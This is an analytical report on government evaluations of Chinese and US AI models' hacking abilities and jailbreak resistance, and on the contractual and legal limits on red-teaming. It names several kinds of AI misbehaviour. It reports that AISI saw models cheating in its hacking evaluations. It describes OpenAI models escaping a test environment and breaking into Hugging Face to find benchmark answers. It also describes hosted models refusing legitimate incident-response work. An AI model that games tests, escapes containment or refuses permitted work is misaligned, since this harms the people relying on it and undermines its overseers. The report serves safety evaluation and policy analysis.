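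By the time CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was combining its benchmark results into one score with item response theory, a method from school testing. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. It fits these values to all the results and puts them on a scale where every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance.

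CAISI found that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, an American model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek picked the ones it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tasks that developers were unlikely to have trained on.

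The "eight months behind" estimate comes from a formula that treats ability as one quantity, so it doesn't show how much the gap varies by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one competition set, but on difficult hacking exercises it scored an estimated 32 percent against 71.

CAISI reversed its previous year's finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Publishing this result suggests that CAISI was not only trying to make American companies look good.

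### GLM-5.2

CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* on July 8, 2026, three weeks after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model and soon after the June order to stop publishing US evaluations. The assessment is the best example of how to test an open-weight model without its developer's help.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake was lowering the model's performance, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, since the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

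The center judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. It then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Chinese and open-weight models therefore need not share the weakness DeepSeek had a year earlier.

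GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on software without any stated malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, as they do for customers, while GLM-5.2 ran with nothing added. The comparison is reasonable because people who download GLM-5.2 get no filters, but it is weak evidence of which company trained its model more carefully. People who download GLM-5.2 can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as the minimum level of possible misuse.

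### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said the weights would follow by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking.

For the first, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark gives partial credit, so a score of 32 percent does not mean the model fully succeeded on a third of the tasks. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any commands on the target.

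The second part was a cyber range, a simulated company network built for attack exercises. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first access to data theft. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the path. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

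| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of the range, out of 10 | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the strongest, in earlier tests |

The institutes gave the ExploitBench scores as round numbers. The decimals come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Shen also points out that the US models are unnamed. The GLM-5.2 report was more transparent and listed each American model with its score. The best of those, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 57.2 percent, so the unnamed models were probably newer or had more generous limits. GLM-5.2's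 score on the same benchmark rose from 21.4 percent in that report to 24.4 percent here, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences, though Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger, at nearly eight points.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average across ten attempts, which is less than half the work. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The average includes the one complete run, and the other nine attempts averaged about step 15.

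UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access and told it to. The range is easier than most real networks in some important ways. Nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a way through exists.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. Once Moonshot released the weights, users could avoid the company's monitoring too.

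### What the hosting and the disabled safeguards change

The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3, citing the specifics of its hosting setup without explaining further. The weights were not yet public, so the institutes presumably used a copy on someone else's servers. They may have held tests back because whoever runs the servers can read every task, which would spoil a private benchmark for future use.

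As a result, the institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for the other models use more tasks and more kinds of task. The institutes acknowledge this and give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. But a wider margin can't correct for an unrepresentative benchmark, and ExploitBench may be unusually hard for Chinese models. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GLM-5.2 scored 37 percent as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but 60 percent as high on a broader set of hacking exercises. If Kimi K3 has a similar profile, the joint test makes it look further behind than a full set of tests would have.

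The other limit is that the institutes tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards (the filters and monitoring that normally surround a model) disabled. This was the right choice for comparing ability because filters can hide it, especially since Kimi K3's own safeguards did not interfere.

The institutes tested versions of the US models that the public can't get, and The Decoder notes that the abilities they found are almost impossible to reach through ordinary access. They tested Kimi K3 in roughly the form that anyone could download a few days later. This makes the scores the wrong comparison for someone who wants to know what a criminal could use today. For a criminal without special access, the practical gap must be smaller than 76 against 32, and Kimi K3 may be more useful on some tasks. The institutes did not publish scores for the US models with their filters on, so the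 size of the gap is unknown.

The disabled safeguards also mean that this testing was only partly done without developers' cooperation. CAISI and UK AISI needed nothing special from Moonshot, but the American half of the comparison depended on help from US developers, with whom CAISI has agreements. An evaluator with only public access could have produced the Kimi K3 results in the table but not the US results beside them.

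### How much 41 tasks and ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of 41 tasks, but it might still succeed occasionally. If the tasks were a random sample and the model's true success rate was p, the chance of failing all 41 would be (1 − p)⁴¹. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 7 percent, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one task in 14. The leading US models succeeded on 49 percent, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

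The range results are much less certain. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, one complete run in ten would give a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 44.5 percent for the true success rate. An attacker would need about 400 attempts for one success at the bottom of that interval, and two or three at the top. For a model that finished seven runs in ten, the same method gives 35 to 93 percent, which overlaps slightly with the first interval. If the two models were equally reliable, a split as lopsided as one against seven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The stronger American model is therefore very likely more reliable, but ten runs per model are too few to show by how much.

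Both calculations assume random sampling, which is doubtful. All 41 tasks involve flaws in a single program, V8, and the benchmark's designers selected them from flaws that people had already found and fixed. If the same protection in V8 stopped Kimi K3 every time, the 41 failures are closer to one failure seen 41 times. Its true success rate might then be close to zero on V8 but well above 7 percent on other software, and the benchmark could not detect the difference.

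All ten attempts were on the same network, so they show how consistent the model is there. More attempts would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show how the model would do against a company with a different network layout or with staff watching for intruders.

AISI found in other work that raising the cap on computing power changes a model's measured ability, so some failures might become successes under a higher cap. It also reported in July 2026 that it had seen cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating can let a model succeed without the skill that the task is supposed to measure. The claim that Kimi K3 can attack a small network by itself depends on its one complete run, and the joint assessment doesn't mention whether anyone checked that run for cheating.

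### How far behind open-weight models are

Also in July 2026, UK AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available to anyone, without filters and with no way to withdraw it.

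The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which each model attempted five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. The two institutes work closely together and share some software, but they used different tasks, so their agreement gives the result some support.

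The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall on a network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan, and evaluators can't tell which from its progress alone.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the headline finding less well. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The gap was therefore more than seven months for this model and this kind of task. However, UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to maximize their performance, as a criminal group with one favorite model and plenty of time might.

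The open models are also cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could afford about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra runs would help only where failure is partly a matter of luck, not where the model always gets stuck at the same step. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but this was hardly an obstacle because the testers simply asked again.

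UK AISI made this estimate just after two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. It warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would follow as quickly. The Decoder suggested one reason they might not. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would learn programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. This theory fits Kimi K3's results, but the accusation is unproven and the theory relies on the same narrow set of tests.

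Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger defenses (UK AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, which means that the closed models' big jump in the spring had reached freely downloadable weights by November.

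## The Pentagon's trials of OpenAI models while OpenAI barred military use

In March 2026, Wired reported that the Pentagon had tried out OpenAI's models in 2023 as a customer of Microsoft, which sells them through its Azure cloud service. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. Unlike Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without an account, OpenAI's main models are closed, so anyone who tests them has to be some company's customer and accept its terms of service. Whether the Pentagon broke a rule depends mostly on whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's rules applied.

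### What is confirmed about the trials

Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* says that Wired relied on unnamed sources for its claim that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access.

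Part of the story had been public for almost three years. Microsoft announced the government service on June 7, 2023, in *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*. Around the same time, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that the Defense Technical Information Center, the part of the Pentagon that gathers and shares military research, would be experimenting with the models. An official at the center had confirmed the plan, which is better evidence than an anonymous tip, but a plan doesn't prove that the experiments took place. "Experimenting" could also mean either a structured evaluation with scored answers or a few employees trying out a chatbot.

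Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Intercept took this to rule out any official use by the Pentagon, and OpenAI seems to have read the ban broadly too. When it dropped "military and warfare", it said it wanted to be able to discuss national security work such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would hardly have needed a new policy for that if the old one had banned only dangerous uses, a narrower reading that would have allowed summarizing research papers for a military library.

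Microsoft made a proposal in October 2023 that is much harder to reconcile with the ban. At a Pentagon training seminar, the company suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which help commanders follow a battle and coordinate fire. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed the proposal. Microsoft replied that it had made the pitch but had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Both of OpenAI's statements are compatible with the Azure trials, because Microsoft was the seller.

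Microsoft told The Intercept in 2024 that its usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. In 2026, it likewise told Wired that its own terms had governed the service.

OpenAI's replacement policy of January 2024 kept a rule against using its service to harm people, including by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use. By June 2025, OpenAI was working directly with the Pentagon's CDAO in a pilot program worth up to $200 million. Access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft had also expanded, with Microsoft announcing in April 2025 that Azure OpenAI could handle US government data at every level of classification (Microsoft, 2025).

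### Which contract binds whom

If the information center had bought access directly from OpenAI, its contract would have included the ban, because OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 prohibited customers from using its services in any way that violated its policies (OpenAI, 2023).

An agency that buys through Azure has a contract with Microsoft, which has a separate contract with OpenAI. Because a contract normally binds only its parties, OpenAI could not enforce its usage policy against an agency that had agreed only to Microsoft's terms. OpenAI could have complained to Microsoft, but only if their agreement required Microsoft to impose the ban on its customers. Microsoft's position is therefore a plausible account of what the Pentagon had agreed to, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft kept its promises to OpenAI. In its 2024 reply to The Intercept, OpenAI restated its policy without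 accusing Microsoft of breaking it.

The same arrangement appeared in Israel. Fortune (2025), citing documents and data, reported that the Israeli military bought OpenAI models through Azure, while OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military. A developer's statement that it has no partnership with an army is therefore poor evidence that the army isn't using its models.

Not every reseller substitutes its own terms. Carahsoft, which sells software to US agencies, distributes an agreement in which OpenAI contracts directly with the agency, even if the agency orders from and pays the reseller. To know which tests it may run, an agency has to check whose terms are attached to its order.

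Developers have also tried to extend their rules to resellers' customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who reach its Claude models through cloud providers and authorized resellers. Anthropic presumably relies on those companies to write the policy into their own contracts, since a policy posted online can't bind someone who never agreed to it. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required its prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. However, existing agreements continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), so the new rule may change little for an established partner such as Microsoft.

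The only contract covering a downloaded model is usually the license that comes with the weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the open-source MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy and change the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. It doesn't forbid jailbreaking, retraining or military use. Other licenses are stricter. Meta's terms for its Llama models barred military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies. The developer can sue someone who breaks such a license, but can't cut off their access by closing an account. If the evaluator rents a copy on another company's servers, that company's terms also apply.

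### The clauses that restrict testing

The current usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict outside testing but allow more of it with permission. The table compares the relevant clauses of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around safeguards | Banned, as is "unsolicited safety testing" | Banned without prior authorization, including by jailbreaking |
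| Forbidden subjects | Weapons and malicious hacking, among others; intelligence and national security purposes need approval | Designing or testing weapons, hacking without the system owner's permission, and battlefield management, among others |
| Training other models on the answers | Banned if the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's | Banned for any AI model without prior authorization |
| Ways to get permission | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | Prior authorization, tailored government contracts, and verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences |
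| Penalties | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal | Warning, slower service, suspension or termination |

OpenAI expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking," so an evaluator may give its models 300 factual questions and publish the score. An evaluator who uses jailbreaks without permission clearly breaks the rules. The rules are less clear about the common test in which an evaluator makes 50 plainly harmful requests and counts the refusals. This test doesn't bypass any safeguard, but it does test safety, and the policy doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing," so a cautious agency would ask OpenAI first.

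The lists of forbidden subjects create another problem, because an evaluator can find out whether a model will help design a biological weapon only by asking it to. The evaluator can argue that a test question is not an attempt to design a weapon, but a monitoring system checks only the request. Evaluators who test for the most serious dangers are therefore among the customers most likely to lose their accounts.

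OpenAI also bans reverse engineering, in both its standard agreement and the version for federal agencies. The federal version defines this broadly, to include stealing a model by querying it and any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of the service. OpenAI's new usage policy adds a ban on extracting a model's protected reasoning by getting around safeguards. Colville and colleagues tried to uncover Qwen3's hidden rules, and a similar attempt on a closed OpenAI model could well break these clauses.

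The bans on training other models can affect evaluators who have no wish to compete. An evaluator with thousands of answers to grade may train a small model to grade them. OpenAI's customer agreement lets customers train models that sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute them to others. Anthropic's usage policy requires prior authorization for training any AI model on Claude's answers. OpenAI's ban also covers answers collected during an evaluation and later supplied for training a competing model, so an evaluator could get into trouble by giving its test transcripts to a developer that uses them this way.

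The approval rule matters most to intelligence services. If Estonia's service repeated its comparison of DeepSeek with Western systems today and included ChatGPT, it would apparently need OpenAI's approval, because it would be using the product for intelligence purposes. Estonia would probably qualify under OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, which give priority to the United States and its allies and also take into account a partner's democratic governance, respect for human rights and oversight. But OpenAI would be deciding who may test its own product, and it would know about the test in advance.

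Neither policy gives outsiders a standing right to red-team. Some researchers want a safe harbor, a general promise that developers won't punish good-faith testing, so that testers wouldn't have to ask permission each time.

### When the customer is a US agency

A US agency that clicks "I agree" is often not bound by the terms, as a company usually would be, because only officials with contracting authority can commit the government. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official lacks the claimed authority. An analyst who opens an account to try a chatbot therefore probably doesn't bind the agency to the terms, though the developer can still close the account.

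Even an authorized official can't agree to all standard software terms. These terms often require the customer to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses if the customer's conduct leads to a lawsuit. Because that promise has no upper limit, it conflicts with the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. Since 2013, US procurement rules have made these clauses unenforceable against the government, even when an employee accepts them by clicking a box.

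The General Services Administration approved OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies on April 30, 2026. OpenAI's older standard *Business Terms* required customers to indemnify the company and settle disputes by private arbitration. The federal agreement removes both requirements. It also binds the agency but not its employees personally, so an analyst who breaks a rule at work does not become liable under the contract.

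OpenAI's terms still bar federal customers from bypassing the service's "protective measures or safety mitigations," reverse engineering it, or breaking OpenAI's usage policies. Procurement law gives an agency no general right to jailbreak a product it has bought. Computer misuse law determines whether breaking such terms could also be a crime.

An agency can, however, negotiate permission to red-team a model. If the documents in the federal agreement conflict, the order form overrides the agreement, which overrides the usage policies. An agency whose order form allows red-teaming can therefore do it even though the policies ban bypassing safeguards. Anthropic may similarly tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the safeguards adequate. The Pentagon later tried to negotiate much broader terms of this kind when it demanded use for "all lawful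 purposes."

The federal agreement also makes it harder for OpenAI to change the rules during a contract. An agency is subject to the policies in force when it last signed an order or renewed, unless it starts using a newly added service. Both sides must sign any material change to the agreement. An agency that placed its order in May 2026 is therefore probably still working under the May policies rather than November's.

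### What a developer can do about a breach

If an agency jailbroke an OpenAI model without permission, the federal agreement would require OpenAI to pursue its complaint through the Contract Disputes Act. OpenAI would first submit a claim to the agency's contracting officer, and could then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money and generally can't order an agency to stop testing in such a dispute.

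OpenAI would have trouble proving a large loss, because an evaluator who gets a forbidden answer and only records it in a report costs the company very little. The agreement also limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies, but it would still have to prove its loss.

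Closing the account would hurt the agency more because it would end the test. OpenAI's older standard terms let it suspend a customer for repeated or material violations of its policies. Under the federal agreement, a suspension for breaking the rules is subject to the disputes process, and OpenAI must keep providing the service while a dispute is pending.

OpenAI may, however, suspend service, without notice if necessary, to prevent or end a "Security Emergency," which it defines as any use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability to OpenAI or anyone else. A red-teamer who gets a model to write working attack code might fit that description. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but the broad definition still weakens the agency's protection.

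The agreement could also affect what an agency publishes. The agency owns the model's answers, which suggests that it may report them, but neither side may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. An agency could probably publish a table of scores, though it might need OpenAI's consent to say that it got the model under a contract with the company. This makes it harder to fully describe the test conditions, which readers need to know to judge the scores.

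None of these remedies would have helped OpenAI in 2023. Only a company with a government contract can use the Contract Disputes Act, and the Pentagon's contract for Azure was with Microsoft.

### When safeguards block permitted work

The filters on a product can also block work that the product's terms allow. This happened to the model-sharing company Hugging Face after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026.

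The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face's security team, which didn't know this yet, had a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what the intruder had done.

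Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had assessed earlier that month, and ran it on its own servers. The work took hours instead of the usual days. The switch also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

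Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the blocked models included Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Yet Anthropic's current usage policy allows security research on systems the customer owns, which is what Hugging Face was doing. Under the policy, a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule, and security workers can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification program. The program is more useful to a company that applied before an attack than to one that discovers the problem during it.

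GLM-5.2 may have been useful here because, in CAISI's tests, it did not refuse hacking tasks with no stated malicious intent. A model that answers such requests is convenient for both investigators and criminals.

Hugging Face wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own defenders were blocked. The incident supports that contrast less than it seemed to at the time, because the intruder turned out to be a developer's own models, running in a test with loosened safety limits, rather than a criminal using an unrestricted model. It is still good evidence that filters can stop legitimate work. Hugging Face concluded that companies should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

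Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, calls for giving verified defenders full-strength hacking tools and logging everything they do. Ondrejka is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. He concedes the main objection, that an intruder could use the tools with a defender's stolen credentials or a dishonest employee could misuse them. Logs would help catch such a person but might not stop the first attack. He suggests measuring how long authorized defenders wait for access and how often models refuse approved defensive work. Agencies that test models through customer accounts could use the same figures, because a filter that mistakenly blocks investigators would probably block evaluators too.

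## Legal exemptions that intelligence agencies have and researchers lack

An evaluator that breaks a developer's terms of service usually loses its account and little else, but two US statutes can also make some kinds of testing illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers, and section 1201 of the copyright code forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Both statutes exempt intelligence work, but university researchers have no such exemption. Still, a Supreme Court ruling and two government decisions since 2021 have made ordinary chatbot testing legally safer for them than many had feared.

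### The hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Its broadest offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information as a result. The act applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run a chatbot. It also covers fraud, trade in stolen passwords and damage from malicious code. A company can sue over a violation that cost it at least $5,000, according to a summary of the current code by PolicyRisk.

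Under subsection (f), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US intelligence agency or of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency. This wording has not changed since at least 1990, the year of the latest amendments in Cyber Policy Portal's copy, *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*.

The exemption only removes a prohibition, so an agency still needs legal authority from somewhere else. It also covers few of the bodies that test AI models. The NSA qualifies as an intelligence agency, but CAISI and the CDAO could not easily rely on the exemption. CAISI has had little need for it because it has agreements and downloaded weights. Foreign services don't qualify. Taiwan's bureau cited Taiwan's intelligence law, which gives it no exemption in the United States, but nobody needs an exemption to use an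 app as a customer.

### The copyright exemption

Section 1201, enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by breaking the encryption on a film. The programs around a chatbot are probably copyrighted works, but it is unsettled whether a model's weights are.

Subsection (e) exempts "investigative, protective, information security, or intelligence activity" by government employees, again only if lawfully authorized. According to the treatise Digital Law Online, the Clinton administration added the exception with law enforcement in mind. It is still broader than the exception in the hacking statute because it covers employees of any federal agency, which would include CAISI's, and "a person acting pursuant to a contract with the United States."

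The statute limits "information security" to finding and fixing weaknesses in government computers. That covers testing a chatbot installed on a Defense Department network. An agency that tests the same chatbot on the developer's public website would have to describe its work as investigative, protective or intelligence activity, terms the statute does not define. No court appears to have applied either exemption to a test of an AI model.

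Even without the exemption, a developer would struggle to sue the government under section 1201. In *Blueport v. United States* (2008), a company claimed that the Air Force had bypassed the expiry date built into the company's software. A federal appeals court held that Congress had never agreed to let people sue the government under section 1201.

### What *Van Buren* changed for researchers

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a license plate database in return for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as certain files or databases, but not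 by using a permitted part for a forbidden purpose.

The Van Buren ruling helps people who jailbreak chatbots. A researcher with a paid account is entitled to send prompts to the model and read its answers, and a jailbreak is a prompt. The researcher breaks the developer's usage policy, much as Van Buren broke his department's policy, but doesn't open anyone else's files.

The protection is incomplete because the Court left open whether a contract or policy can make part of a computer off-limits or whether only a technical barrier can. A developer could argue that its usage policy makes the model's forbidden answers off-limits. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would make anyone who asked a chatbot for a forbidden answer guilty of hacking, and the Court had worried about criminalizing commonplace computer use.

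Researchers face more legal risk after a developer bans them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook ordered it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that this was access without authorization. A tester who opens a new account after an express ban could be in a similar position.

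In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the hacking statute for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, provided the work is designed to avoid harm and the results are used mainly to improve security. It does not protect people who find flaws in order to extort the owner, even if they call their work research.

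The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a developer from suing, and the department can withdraw it. It may also not cover much of AI testing. A prompt that makes a model write attack code arguably exposes a security flaw, but one that makes it repeat Chinese propaganda probably doesn't. In 2024 the department planned to revise its guidance on vulnerability disclosure to encourage AI red-teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. That guidance only advises organizations that want to invite testing, so a developer that doesn't want outside testers can ignore it.

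### The Copyright Office's refusal in 2024

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner requested one for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination and other harmful output. Several of them also co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith testing.

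In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the exemption. She considered the research valuable and unlikely to infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers. The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full.

Getting around some of the obstacles that researchers have described may not violate section 1201. A login system is an access control, but most lower courts have held that using a valid password doesn't circumvent one, even if the user lacks permission. By this reasoning, a banned researcher who opens a new account doesn't violate the section. Limits on how many questions a user may send per minute don't qualify as access controls, because they only require the user to wait. OpenAI's documentation explained how to write programs that slow down when they reach the limit.

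Safeguards were the hardest part of the case. The Register distinguished between filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions added to the user's text, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers. She found that none of them works like a lock that needs the right key, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through in normal use. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but she saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

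An exemption would also have done little for the researchers in the examples they gave. Researchers studying jailbreaks had to limit their tests of Baidu's Ernie chatbot because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, twice banned an author who was documenting how its images copied protected works. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The Register found no sign that section 1201 had deterred anyone in either case, and an exemption would not have restored the accounts. Longpre and colleagues had acknowledged that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

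The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but still supported an exemption. It argued that a jailbreak can be circumvention if it reveals the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer has trained the model not to disclose. It also gave more weight to researchers' stated fears of liability, whereas the Register wanted concrete examples of abandoned work. Such examples are hard to collect because people rarely publish anything about studies they decided not to do.

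Another reason she refused was that an exemption might imply that research without one is illegal, when it probably isn't. She also had strong reservations about permitting unauthorized use of other people's servers, because running a model costs money and heavy use by testers could make it harder to offer free or cheap services.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Register's reasoning good news because it clarifies that common research techniques alone don't violate section 1201. That seems right, though her reading doesn't bind a judge, and she repeatedly limited it to the thin evidence before her. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that refusing the exemption was not a judgment on the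 research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201."

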